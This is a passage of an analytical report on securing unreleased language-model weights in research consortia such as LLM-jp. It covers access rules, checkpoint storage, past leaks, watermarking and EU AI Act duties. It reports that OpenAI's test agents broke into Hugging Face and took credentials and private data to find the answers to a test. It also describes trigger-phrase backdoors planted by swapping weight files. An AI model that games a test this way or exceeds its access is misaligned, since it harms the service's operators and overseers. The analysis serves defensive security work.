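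This is a sensible way to run a large seminar. LLM-jp even admits high-school students with a parent's consent, although Slack's terms exclude anyone under 16. The same method would be a poor way to decide who can read a checkpoint, because a representative may know who belongs to the laboratory without knowing who has an account on the training machine. The instructions also don't require the representative to tell NII when someone leaves.

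Applicants must also accept a group policy. Its full terms are unknown, but the joining instructions describe a policy of keeping all discussions, processes, results and failures open. LLM-jp's *Anti-Harassment Policy* applies to every participant, and the steering committee can ask people who disrupt the group to leave. Neither the joining instructions nor the harassment policy covers confidentiality, model storage or compute accounts, but other documents may, such as the conditions for an account.

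ABCI, a Japanese AI supercomputer and one of the machines LLM-jp uses, organises its users into groups. Each group has a "Responsible Person", who automatically receives an account with administrative rights, and one person can belong to several groups. The application documents include a check sheet for non-residents, which may matter for a community with foreign members. As at Jülich, these rules do not determine which group members can open a particular checkpoint. The equivalent rules for LLM-jp's other machines are unknown.

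### What participants can reach through Slack

People who join Slack can follow discussions between working groups, which is different from being able to copy files from a cluster. *LLM-jp* credits one contributor with a "model playground" in the Slack workspace and three others with a web version. A playground lets people query a model without giving them its weights. It is unknown whether either playground ever ran an unreleased model.

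Slack channel membership is a poor count of who holds the weights, as the Safety group shows. Its channel had 276 people in September 2025, according to the group's leader (Sekine, 2025), and 342 by May 2026, according to *LLM勉強会 安全性WGの取り組み* (Suzuki, 2026). The group meets twice a month, and its work includes writing test questions about harmful requests, which people can do without running a model.

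LLM-jp also shares much of its know-how with outsiders. LLM-jp's *Resources* provides slides from its study sessions, including a November 2024 talk on the progress of its 172-billion-parameter training run. Such talks help other teams train models and reveal roughly when a useful checkpoint exists, but they contain no weights.

### From the Model Building group to fine-tuning

The people who train a model and the people who tune it often have different employers. According to NII's press release of September 2024, a professor at Tohoku University led the Model Building group and one at the University of Tokyo led the Fine-tuning and Evaluation group. By 2026 LLM-jp had nine working groups, whose leaders came from six institutions.

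LLM-jp's repository for the Model Building group contains the commands for the handover. They date from when the project trained on the shared cloud platform mdx. A user converts a checkpoint from the training software's format and saves the new copy under a directory called `/model`. The tuning and evaluation commands then load the model from that directory.

If both groups used these commands, the second group needed only read permission on a directory, and no file had to be sent. This is better for custody than a download to each university, but anyone with read permission on `/model` could probably copy every model stored there, including models they weren't working on. The directory's permissions are unknown.

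The same instructions describe a shared account, `llmjp0`, for starting and watching training runs. Users reach it with `sudo`, a command that lets an approved user act with another account's rights. Sharing the account lets someone else restart a run that crashes at night, but file operations then appear under `llmjp0` instead of a person's name. The system normally records who switched to the account, but if two people use it at once, it may be hard to tell which of them copied a file.

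Records of tuning runs could also be scattered across personal accounts, which would make it hard for the project to use them for an inventory. By default, the tuning script sends its log to the user's personal account on Weights & Biases, an outside service for tracking experiments. Users have to change a setting to send the log to LLM-jp's account. Such logs normally contain scores and settings, which would help establish who used a checkpoint.

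Some of the instructions concern models that may never have been published. One example converts a checkpoint of a 175-billion-parameter model, saved at step 21,000. LLM-jp had trained a trial model of that size on ABCI, so if the conversion took place on mdx, someone had copied at least 350 GB of weights between the two sites. Another example uploads a 7-billion-parameter test model, saved at step 63,500, to Hugging Face. Neither model appears on LLM-jp's page of published models (*リリース*), but the page also omits two models that NII did publish, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a model was withheld.

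### How many people could read the files

*LLM-jp* credits contributors by task, much as Teuken's model card does. It names 50 people in the three groups that worked on infrastructure, model building, and tuning and evaluation for versions 1.0 and 2.0. The table sorts them by how likely they were to need the weights and counts each person once.

| Credited task | People |
|---|---|
| Trained a base model or ran the test runs for version 2.0 | 6 |
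| Tuned a model | 4 |
| Evaluated version 2.0 | 3 |
| Set up or managed the training machines | 5 |
| Other tasks in the three groups | 32 |
| Total | 50 |

The 18 people in the first four rows very likely could read model files at some point. The remaining 32 include people who surveyed methods, wrote test questions or analysed a model's answers, none of which requires the weights, and others who compared training software and may well have had accounts on the cluster. A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 20 to 50 people could read the weights at some point up to mid-2024, or 1% to 3% of the 1,500 participants.

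The estimate could be too high, because some tuning used base models that were already public, so a few of the 18 may never have handled unreleased weights. It could also be too low, because it leaves out mdx's administrators, uncredited assistants and the Safety group, where at least one more person ran safety-tuning experiments. It is also weak evidence about 2026, when LLM-jp was much larger and used other machines.

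Employers are harder to count because the paper's credits do not include affiliations, but NII's press release identifies some of the people. The Tohoku professor who led the Model Building group was one of two people who trained version 1.0, and the person who managed the mdx environment worked at the University of Tokyo. This strongly suggests that both universities were holders, meaning their staff could copy the weights. The Tokyo Institute of Technology probably was too, because one of its professors helped set up the training machines.

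NII probably joined them by April 2024, when it opened a research centre for language models with about 30 researchers and developers. The centre now issues the licences for LLM-jp's largest published model, which it could hardly do without control of the model's weights. The centre's staff would be a better starting point than the Slack directory for listing who has access.

### Moving between machines

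LLM-jp has repeatedly changed machines as its models grew and new public funding became available. Each move can add another operator that stores unreleased weights.

| Model | Documented training site | Status on 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | mdx | Public |
| 175B trial | ABCI | Not on the release page |
| 172B | Google Cloud Japan, then SAKURA Internet | Tuned final version public, base model by approval |
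| LLM-jp-4 8B and 32B-A3B | ABCI 3.0 | Public |
| LLM-jp-4 332B-A31B | Unknown | Planned by March 2027, not on the release page |

The 172B run is the clearest case of a transfer. The team trained the model on about 0.4 trillion tokens at Google Cloud Japan under the economy ministry's GENIAC programme, then continued training at SAKURA Internet, a Japanese cloud company, with money from the education ministry. Continuing there would normally have required a resumable checkpoint, which takes up 2.1 to 2.4 TB for a model of this size.

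Both companies appear on LLM-jp's list of institutions, but they probably stored the weights because they supplied the machines. A rented cloud can be set up so that the provider's staff cannot easily read a customer's files. It is unknown whether LLM-jp set up these two that way, or whether anyone deleted the copy at Google Cloud after the move.

ABCI lists the project behind LLM-jp-4 under NII, with Kurohashi as its representative, from April 2025 to March 2026. During the last five months, teams in a model-tuning contest also used ABCI. Kurohashi, in *大規模言語モデル等の透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*, describes their work under a separately listed NII project. If the two projects had separate user groups and storage, the contestants could not have read LLM-jp-4's checkpoints. A single group would have been easier to administer but could have exposed the models shortly before release. The separate listing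 suggests that NII avoided this, but it doesn't show how the permissions were set.

### The storage needed for 100 checkpoints

In September 2024 NII published a preview of the 172B model, which it had trained on about 0.7 trillion of a planned 2.1 trillion tokens. The team had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 100,000, and NII said that it would make all of them available. In the 16-bit format, the weights in each one take up

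172 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 344 GB.

The 100 checkpoints together therefore take up 34.4 TB. If the team also kept the optimizer data for each, the total would be 206 to 241 TB, and converted copies would add to that. A full run of 2.1 trillion tokens at the same pace would take about 300,000 steps and produce 300 checkpoints, or about 103 TB of weights.

A thief would need only the newest checkpoint, which is normally the best, rather than the full 34 TB. At one gigabit per second, copying that checkpoint would take about 46 minutes, while copying the full set would take more than three days. An alarm set to detect transfers of tens of terabytes would therefore miss the theft that matters most. It might also flag legitimate transfers, because researchers who study how a model changes during training want the whole series.

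Keeping so many checkpoints makes access harder to manage in other ways. Those from near the end of the run are almost as useful as the final one, so restricting only the final one would achieve little. Permissions have to cover the whole directory from the start of the run, as well as any copies the team converts for evaluation.

It is unclear whether NII kept its promise to release the intermediate checkpoints. LLM-jp's English release page links to "Checkpoints" for the 8B and 32B-A3B base models of LLM-jp-4 but not for the 172B model, though that model's checkpoints may be available elsewhere.

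### The restricted 172B base model

NII offered the preview only to approved applicants under a limited licence, explaining that the model was not ready for practical services even after safety tuning. For the final version, LLM-jp published the tuned model openly but required approval for the base model, and still did on 26 November 2026.

The best-known exception to LLM-jp's openness is a base model that people must request, as with Teuken. Unlike OpenGPT-X, NII has published the conditions. Under NII's *LLM-jp-3 172B Terms of Use*, each user needs individual permission. Users may copy, modify and commercially use the model, but may not pass on the weights or a modified version. They can sell a service based on the model as long as customers can't download the model itself. They are also responsible for any export permission required under Japanese or US law.

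These terms limit who may receive the model, but they don't require recipients to restrict access within their organisation, report a leak or delete old copies. A user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the model and must compensate NII for any damage. But NII would first have to discover the breach, and it might not be able to tell which recipient leaked an unmarked file.

The number of approved users is unknown. Each holds weights that the public still cannot freely download, although anyone can build on the public tuned version, as with Teuken.

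### The LLM-jp-4 models

The newer models have simpler conditions. NII released LLM-jp-4 8B and 32B-A3B in spring 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The second has about 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. All the parameters still have to be stored, so its 16-bit weights take up about 64 GB.

The training dates for these models are unknown. If all their training took place under the ABCI project listed for LLM-jp-4, the exposure window was at most a little over a year. It was probably much shorter, because the first useful checkpoint would have appeared partway through that period.

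By late November 2026, LLM-jp had added a 33-billion-parameter model and tuned models numbered 4.1 to the series. The release page asks businesses to follow the AI guideline that Japan's government adopted in December 2025 when using the models. The page did not include LLM-jp-4 332B-A31B, which NII had announced for the fiscal year ending in March 2027. It is unknown how far that model's training had progressed. Its weights would take up about 664 GB, nearly twice as much as the 172B model's.

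### Does theft matter if the models will be public?

LLM-jp arguably has little reason to protect its weights before release. It plans to release its models publicly, so a thief would only get them early. Access controls would also slow down a project that depends on volunteers from many institutions. LLM-jp's record mostly supports this argument.

Pre-release copies of LLM-jp's first models would have been nearly worthless. The best tuned variant of version 1.0 averaged 38.6% on six English tests, compared with 52.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that was already available. LLM-jp-4 would have been a more attractive target. On the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, LLM-jp-4 8B scored 7.54 out of 10, against 7.33 for gpt-oss-20b and 7.14 for Qwen3-8B. NII ran this comparison itself, using another language model as the judge. Even if the scores are accurate,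 a company that stole the 8B model would have gained a small advantage in Japanese for a few months at most.

But the objection depends on the consortium publishing the model. If tests showed that a model could give dangerous help, LLM-jp might decide to withhold it, and anyone who had already copied the weights could ignore that decision. No such case is known at LLM-jp. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* explains that NII later published two early versions of the 172B model for research, even though faulty training settings had made them perform poorly.

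LLM-jp has also published models that did badly on safety tests. Three people rated its version 2.0 models' answers to 61 risky questions. At least two raters considered 69% of the answers from the model without special safety data to be violations, compared with 48% for the version with the most safety training. LLM-jp released both, along with one in between. A 13-billion-parameter model from 2024 could do only limited damage, so releasing them was probably reasonable, but it means the project has had little practice withholding a model on safety grounds.

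That could change, because Suzuki's list of the Safety group's current work includes a dataset on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. If LLM-jp uses tests for these threats to decide on releases, it should run them while few people can read the weights. Otherwise, copies would already have spread by the time the results came in.

The risk of tampering is a stronger reply to the objection because it does not depend on secrecy. Someone who can replace a file before release could make the model behave badly when its input contains a particular phrase. Everyone who downloaded the published model would then get the altered version. There is no evidence that this has happened to an LLM-jp model.

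The Model Building group's instructions prohibit direct changes to the main version of the code except when absolutely necessary, which encourages review. The procedure for uploading weights has no similar step. A user logs in to Hugging Face with a write token, the login program stores the token in that user's home directory, and a script uploads the model. LLM-jp may have given such tokens to very few people or checked uploads in another way.

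The usual protection is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it before and after the upload. But a hash only detects changes made after someone has computed it, and converting a checkpoint legitimately changes the file. A second person could repeat the conversion from the original checkpoint and confirm that the two results match. This would take perhaps an hour for a small model, would also catch accidental errors, and wouldn't require LLM-jp to keep anything secret.

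The objection also weakens as the models improve. LLM-jp's version 2.0 models scored at most 3.7 on Japanese MT-Bench in 2024, and the best of the first two LLM-jp-4 models scored 7.8 in 2026. Different judges scored the models, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is clearly large. The 332B model may widen the gap between what LLM-jp holds and what the public can download, at least in Japanese.

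For that model, NII could grant read access by task and keep Slack as open as it is now. A few dozen people on a named list would be enough for training, tuning and evaluation, if the project still divides the work as it did in 2024. The other participants could test the model through a playground until its release.

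## Early access under licence and two leaks of model weights

OpenGPT-X and NII each gave outsiders a withheld base model on request. Other developers had already shared unreleased weights with selected outsiders, and copies leaked in two well-known cases, Meta's first LLaMA models in 2023 and a Mistral model known as miqu in 2024. AI Sweden also gave early access to GPT-SW3. That case is less well known but more like the consortia, because research organisations built the model together and later published it.

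### GPT-SW3's controlled pre-release

GPT-SW3 is a family of models for Swedish and other Nordic languages. AI Sweden, now a TrustLLM partner, built it with the research institute RISE and a media and language group in WASP, a Swedish research programme. *GPT-SW3* (2023), the project's technical paper, notes that developers kept most of the large models of 2020 and 2021 private, and that more developers began releasing theirs from 2022. AI Sweden took a middle course, giving the weights to selected users first and to everyone later.

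In the first round, AI Sweden invited its own partners to test an early version and asked them to fill in a "simple form". A second, wider round began in January 2023, according to Lindholmen Science Park (2023), AI Sweden's host organisation. AI Sweden explained in its invitation that every applicant now had to accept a licence and pass a manual review. WASP described the intended recipients as organisations and individuals in the Nordic language-technology community, and AI Sweden added on the model card that they should be able to contribute something. They could come from companies, public bodies or universities.

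Recipients had to promise not to use the models in ways that might cause harm, and to share what they learned with AI Sweden and the wider community. Neither promise covered how they stored the models, so a recipient could keep both and still leave the files on a badly protected server.

In slides from 2023, AI Sweden listed an API (a service that lets other programs query a model) and "limited" serving of models, so some users may not have needed the weights. It is unknown how many applicants received the weights, or whether any of them passed on a copy.

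The restriction was temporary. WASP later announced the open release of six model sizes, from 126 million to 40 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. In the usual 16-bit format, the smallest is about 0.25 GB and the largest about 80 GB. AI Sweden described the release as the end of the development phase. The release also ended the exposure window for those six models.

### LLaMA: from approved researchers to a torrent in a week

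Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and let approved applicants download the weights. It said it would decide on applications case by case, according to CyberScoop. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* lists researchers, government officials and members of civil society among those who could get access. The number of people Meta approved is unknown.

The restriction lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan on 3 March. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so the developer can't stop the spread by shutting down one server. Somebody also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

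It is less certain who leaked the files. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked copy still contained a unique identifier that Meta had included to trace leaks. If so, the copy probably came from an approved user, although someone else could have taken it from that user. The report is second-hand, and it is unknown whether Meta identified anyone.

Meta's public response was mild. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company aimed to share models like LLaMA with researchers to help evaluate them. Several days after the leak, Analytics India Magazine wrote that Meta seemed to have taken no action and that the torrent still worked. In June, in a letter that Hawley (2023) published, US senators asked Meta's chief executive how the company had assessed the risks, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model.

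The restriction still limited people who respected it. A team at Stanford tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, creating Alpaca, but held back the weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while careful researchers kept to the rules. The article concludes that openness does more good overall. That was a reasonable view of early 2023 models, but it depends on how much harm a particular model can do.

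### Miqu: a customer's employee

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face, according to Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*. An anonymous user posted a link to the files on 4chan the same day, The Decoder reports. People who tried the model noticed its prompt format, the layout used for its input text, and began to suspect that it came from the French company Mistral. Some thought Mistral was quietly releasing it, while others suspected an employee or a customer of leaking it, according to VentureBeat.

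Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that the model was Mistral's. In a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The post is good evidence of where the model came from, because Mistral had little reason to claim someone else's model, but the account of who leaked it comes from Mistral alone.

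Mensch wrote that Mistral had trained the model because it wanted to start working quickly with "a few selected customers", but also that it had distributed the model "quite openly". Neither phrase gives a number, and the terms that customers accepted are unknown. If Mistral did share the model freely, the leak is weak evidence about schemes with tighter control.

Mensch said the main training finished on the day Mistral released its 7B model, which Contrary Research dates to September 2023. The finished weights were therefore four to five months old when they became public. It is unknown when the customer received its copy.

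People wanted the model even though Mensch called it old. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model whose weights the company had not released. The tests were informal, but they suggest that developers should also protect superseded checkpoints, such as the experimental versions that OpenGPT-X, EuroLLM and LLM-jp did not choose for release.

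The leak also shows a limit of approving access by organisation. Mistral chose the customer, but the customer presumably decided which employees could open the file. LLM-jp's rules for joining have a similar gap. A consortium would need to approve named people at each partner as well as the partner itself.

### What a watermark can identify

A watermark in a weights file is a hidden pattern by which the developer can later recognise the model. If each recipient's copy has a different pattern, the developer can also tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not specify in his post whether Mistral marked each customer's copy differently. Doing so would explain how the company traced the leak, but it could also have learned the source in another way, for instance from the customer.

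The miqu copy was also quantised, meaning someone had stored each weight with fewer bits to make the model smaller and easier to run. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, its 70 billion parameters would take up about 35 GB instead of 140 GB. Quantising rounds the weights, so the leaked file's hash would not match those of the copies the developer sent out. A watermark can survive quantising if it is spread across enough weights.

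Suppose a developer sends a model to 20 recipients. Five yes-or-no marks are enough to tell them apart, because they allow

2⁵ = 32 combinations.

The developer picks a set of weights for each mark and raises them very slightly for "yes" or lowers them for "no". To read the marks, it compares the leaked weights with its original. Rounding will reverse some of the changes, so the developer goes by the majority direction within each set. An invented example shows why repetition helps. If rounding reverses 30% of the changes at random, a majority among 101 weights will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Real rounding errors may not be random.

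A leaker can still try to remove the watermark. Further training may weaken it, and two recipients can compare their copies to see where they differ. An identifier in a separate file would be easier to remove, and it is unclear whether LLaMA's reported identifier was in the weights or in a separate file. A watermark also identifies only which copy leaked, and that copy may have been stolen from its recipient.

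Watermarks suit early-access schemes better than joint training. A developer that sends out 20 copies can put a different mark in each one first. In a consortium, many people may read the same checkpoint from one directory, so any copies they make will be identical. The partners would have to mark each copy as it left the training site and stop people from taking unmarked ones. Even then, a watermark could deter a recipient who knows about it, but it can help trace a leak only after someone finds the file, and it can't bring back the copies.

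### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, where several of the consortia publish their models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible and said they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. No recipient broke the terms of a licence. Hugging Face stores public and private files for many projects, so a single intrusion could in principle expose weights from several consortia.

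Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), left open whether customers' data was affected. The company answered more fully on 27 July in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's main finding on customer content. OpenAI published its own technical report in August.

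| Company and date | What it reported the agents had reached | Customers' private weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Assessment of customer data unfinished |
| Hugging Face, 27 July | Five customer datasets that appeared related to the test, and records of search queries | Not among the customer content accessed |
| OpenAI, August | Production credentials, four private code repositories, rows from private datasets and private test archives | None listed among the files taken |

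By the companies' own accounts, the agents did not reach customers' private model weights. The four code repositories belonged to Hugging Face, and the private archives contained material for cybersecurity tests. The finding is stronger because the two companies broadly agree, but they investigated together and both had reputations to protect.

The outcome probably depended partly on the fact that the agents were searching for test answers. An intruder with the same credentials who wanted unreleased models might have looked elsewhere. It is unknown how much private model storage those credentials would have given access to.

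Researchers cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* said agents had also taken over two Hugging Face user accounts in May. They found no evidence that this earlier activity led to a breach of the site, but someone who controls an account can usually open its private files without one. It is unknown whether either account had access to unreleased weights.

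Fireworks, another shared service, runs and trains open models for its customers. It disclosed that intruders had viewed some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. The security company Wiz counted Fireworks among at least nine AI development platforms that reported intrusions in October 2026. There is no sign that any of the five consortia used Fireworks. If a consortium did upload a checkpoint to such a service, the consortium's own access list would not protect that copy from a break-in at the provider.

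### Why the two leaks give no leak rate

LLaMA and miqu are famous because they leaked. Developers seldom report sharing weights with testers when nothing goes wrong, so nobody knows how many such schemes there have been. Two leaks would be a rate of 10% among 20 schemes but 0.5% among 400. The number of leaks is also uncertain, because these two were discovered only when someone posted the files publicly, and a recipient who quietly gave a copy to a competitor might never be found out.

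It is also impossible to calculate a rate per recipient, because the number of recipients is unknown for GPT-SW3, LLaMA and miqu. The leaks do confirm that a single failure is enough to expose the weights, which is the assumption behind the earlier formula for the chance of at least one theft. Even if every other approved LLaMA user followed Meta's rules, the weights still became available to everyone.

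Consortium partners may be more careful than early-access recipients. They have signed contracts with one another, may have to pay damages for a breach, and often hope to win the next grant together. An applicant who receives a file after filling in a form has less to lose. But partners may have access for months, to many checkpoints, and through accounts that nobody reviews. It is unclear from the two leaks which effect matters more.

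The papers, model cards and announcements about OpenGPT-X, EuroLLM, TrustLLM, OpenEuroLLM and LLM-jp report no leak of unreleased weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because such documents would be unlikely to mention one. A leak might also have attracted little attention, because most of these models had little value to a thief.

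## What European and Japanese rules require of a training consortium

The EU's AI Act directly covers the theft of model weights, but only for the most powerful models, and none of the five consortia is known to have trained one. Other EU laws protect an organisation's computer systems in general or restrict transfers abroad. Japan's AI law relies on voluntary cooperation. For now, the clearest duties to protect unreleased weights probably come from the partners' own contracts, such as the confidentiality terms in the standard EU templates.

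### The cybersecurity duty in the AI Act

*Article 55* of the Act requires providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and a systemic risk is a large-scale danger specific to the most capable ones. The provider is, roughly, whoever puts the model on the market. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a serious breach in which someone copies out the weights as a serious incident.

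The Act does not define "adequate" or adopt a standard such as the security levels that RAND has proposed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement began a year later. The Commission can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

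The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 seems to have survived. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, lists 11 changes and concludes that none rolled back a rule already in force, and Article 55 was already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as delays for high-risk systems, new bans and wider enforcement powers for the AI Office. This evidence is strong but indirect, because both sources are summaries of the amended law.

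Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter is much more specific than the Act. Signatories commit to track the devices and locations that store unreleased weights, restrict and monitor access, encrypt stored copies, and guard against insider threats. These commitments last until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

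The chapter exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already free to download. Most of the consortium models would probably qualify even if they were large enough for the duty to apply. EuroLLM-22B, for example, trailed the freely available Qwen-3-14B on MMLU-Pro, although a consortium could dispute which tests should decide the comparison.

### How far the consortium models are from the threshold

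The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For large dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the European Commission gives the same formula that dated the EuroLLM-22B run, with six operations per parameter per token. For Teuken's later base model, this comes to

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10¹² ≈ 2.5 × 10²³.

The table applies the formula to one model from each consortium. LLM-jp's figure assumes its 172B run reached the planned 2.1 trillion tokens. The last column shows how much text a model of the same size would need to reach the threshold.

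| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Distance below 10²⁵ | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM 7.8B | 7.8 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 93 times | 214 trillion |
| Teuken-7B, version 0.6 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 40 times | 238 trillion |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 18 times | 74 trillion |
| Prelude | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 18 times | 183 trillion |
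| LLM-jp 172B | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times | 9.7 trillion |

Only a large error in these estimates would change the result. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, which would still leave LLM-jp's model at no more than about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It also allows a second method, multiplying the number of GPUs by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Teuken's 812,000 GPU hours match the estimate above if the GPUs averaged about 29% of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, which is plausible.

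The total also has to include fine-tuning and any synthetic training data that the provider generated and did not publish. It excludes evaluation and experiments that the team used only to learn from, so most of OpenGPT-X's 13 design tests would not count. Fine-tuning adds little. *EuroLLM-22B* describes five passes over about 10.6 million examples. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per example, this would add about 1% to the training total.

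A consortium could still cross the threshold without an extraordinary run. A dense model as large as LLM-jp's 172B, trained on as much text as Prelude was, would take about 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenEuroLLM's allocation of 10 million GPU hours would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations if each GPU sustained about 280 trillion operations per second. Only the newest of its machines can sustain that rate, and the project has to divide the hours among many models.

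For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. The name of LLM-jp's planned 332B-A31B model suggests that about 31 billion of its 332 billion parameters will be active at a time. If so, training would reach the threshold at roughly 54 trillion tokens, not the 5 trillion obtained by counting all the parameters.

A consortium could come under the duty in two other ways. The Commission can designate a model with a smaller training run if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The guidelines also treat a consortium as a new provider if it modifies someone else's systemic-risk model and the modification takes more than about a third of the original training operations. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations, that would be 3.3 × 10²⁴, about one and a half times LLM-jp's planned 172B run.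 Teuken and EuroLLM-22B started from scratch, so the modification rule does not affect them.

The threshold may change. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. As of April, the Commission had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Raising the threshold would put the consortia even further below it.

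### Duties for smaller models

The European Commission uses a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a guide to whether a language model counts as general-purpose. All five models in the table exceed it, although TrustLLM's is only about 8% above it, well within the permitted error. Their providers may therefore need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. None of these duties requires anyone to protect unreleased weights.

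Providers of open-source models are exempt from preparing the technical documentation only if the licence allows commercial use and redistribution. LLM-jp's *Release* lists five versions of the 172B model that require approval and limit redistribution. The limits on redistribution would disqualify them, but the approval requirement alone need not, because the Commission accepts reasonable identity checks for safety and security. Teuken's version 0.6 would not qualify either if its licence forbids commercial use. The model card describes it as designed for non-commercial use, which may not amount to a ban.

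It is also uncertain whether the Act covers every research release. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it charges nothing. The argument that the rules don't apply is stronger for a university that posts a model purely for research than for a consortium that also offers to adapt the model for companies, as Fraunhofer did with Teuken.

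### The legal provider may not hold the weights

If a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and then places that model on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider under the guidelines, though in some cases the consortium itself may be. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the contracts between the partners matter. Uploading the model to a site such as Hugging Face does not make the host the provider.

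On this reading, Linköping University is probably the provider of TrustLLM's models, and Charles University the provider of OpenEuroLLM's. Fraunhofer, which led OpenGPT-X, is the obvious candidate for Teuken. NII names itself as the provider in its licence for the 172B model, though the Act may use the word differently. The Act covers providers outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market. EuroLLM's provider is less clear because the launch documents list partners without naming one as legally responsible.

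The provider can have less control over the files than another organisation does. Prelude's checkpoints were on Cineca's disks in Italy, while the project's coordinator, Charles University, is in Prague. If a future OpenEuroLLM model crossed the threshold under the same arrangement, Charles University would probably be responsible for protecting weights on machines it does not run. Article 55 would not place the same duty directly on Cineca or on a partner that downloaded a checkpoint for testing.

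The coordinator would therefore need to write its duty into the consortium agreement and its contracts with the computing centres. It would need the right to see access lists, refuse transfers and be told of a breach in time to report it. Perhaps few coordinators have these rights today, because ordinary research projects give them little reason to ask.

### Does the duty apply before release?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that a separate article also excludes this work from the Act's scope. Read literally, these exclusions would cover every checkpoint in the exposure window, and the cybersecurity duty would begin only when the weights were published and there was no longer any point in keeping them secret.

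The European Commission considers a model's life to start with the main training run and says security should, where appropriate, cover that whole life. A provider that plans to use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, which can be before training begins. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also calls for testing before a model first goes on the market. These early duties would make little sense if the Act applied only after a model's release.

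The two positions are consistent if the exclusions cover research that nobody intends to put on the market, while duties for a model planned for release begin at the start of its main training run. This is probably the best reading, but the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Withheld models are the hardest case. Suppose a consortium trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, intending to publish it, and then finds that it gives dangerous help. If the consortium keeps the model for research only, it could argue that the exclusions now apply. The legal duty to protect the weights might then end when a theft would do the most harm.

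A consortium could also place a model on the market without publishing it. The Commission's examples include copying a model onto a customer's own computers. Fraunhofer may have done this when it sent Teuken's first base model to companies on request. Publishing a checkpoint during training could also count as placing a model on the market. The guidelines treat the different stages of a model's development as one model, so publishing the first one may bring the rest of the training run into scope. Neither Teuken nor Prelude triggered the cybersecurity duty, because both are far below the threshold.

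### The Commission's requests of August 2026

In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that this was the first regulatory move under the Act. It followed several hacking incidents involving AI models.

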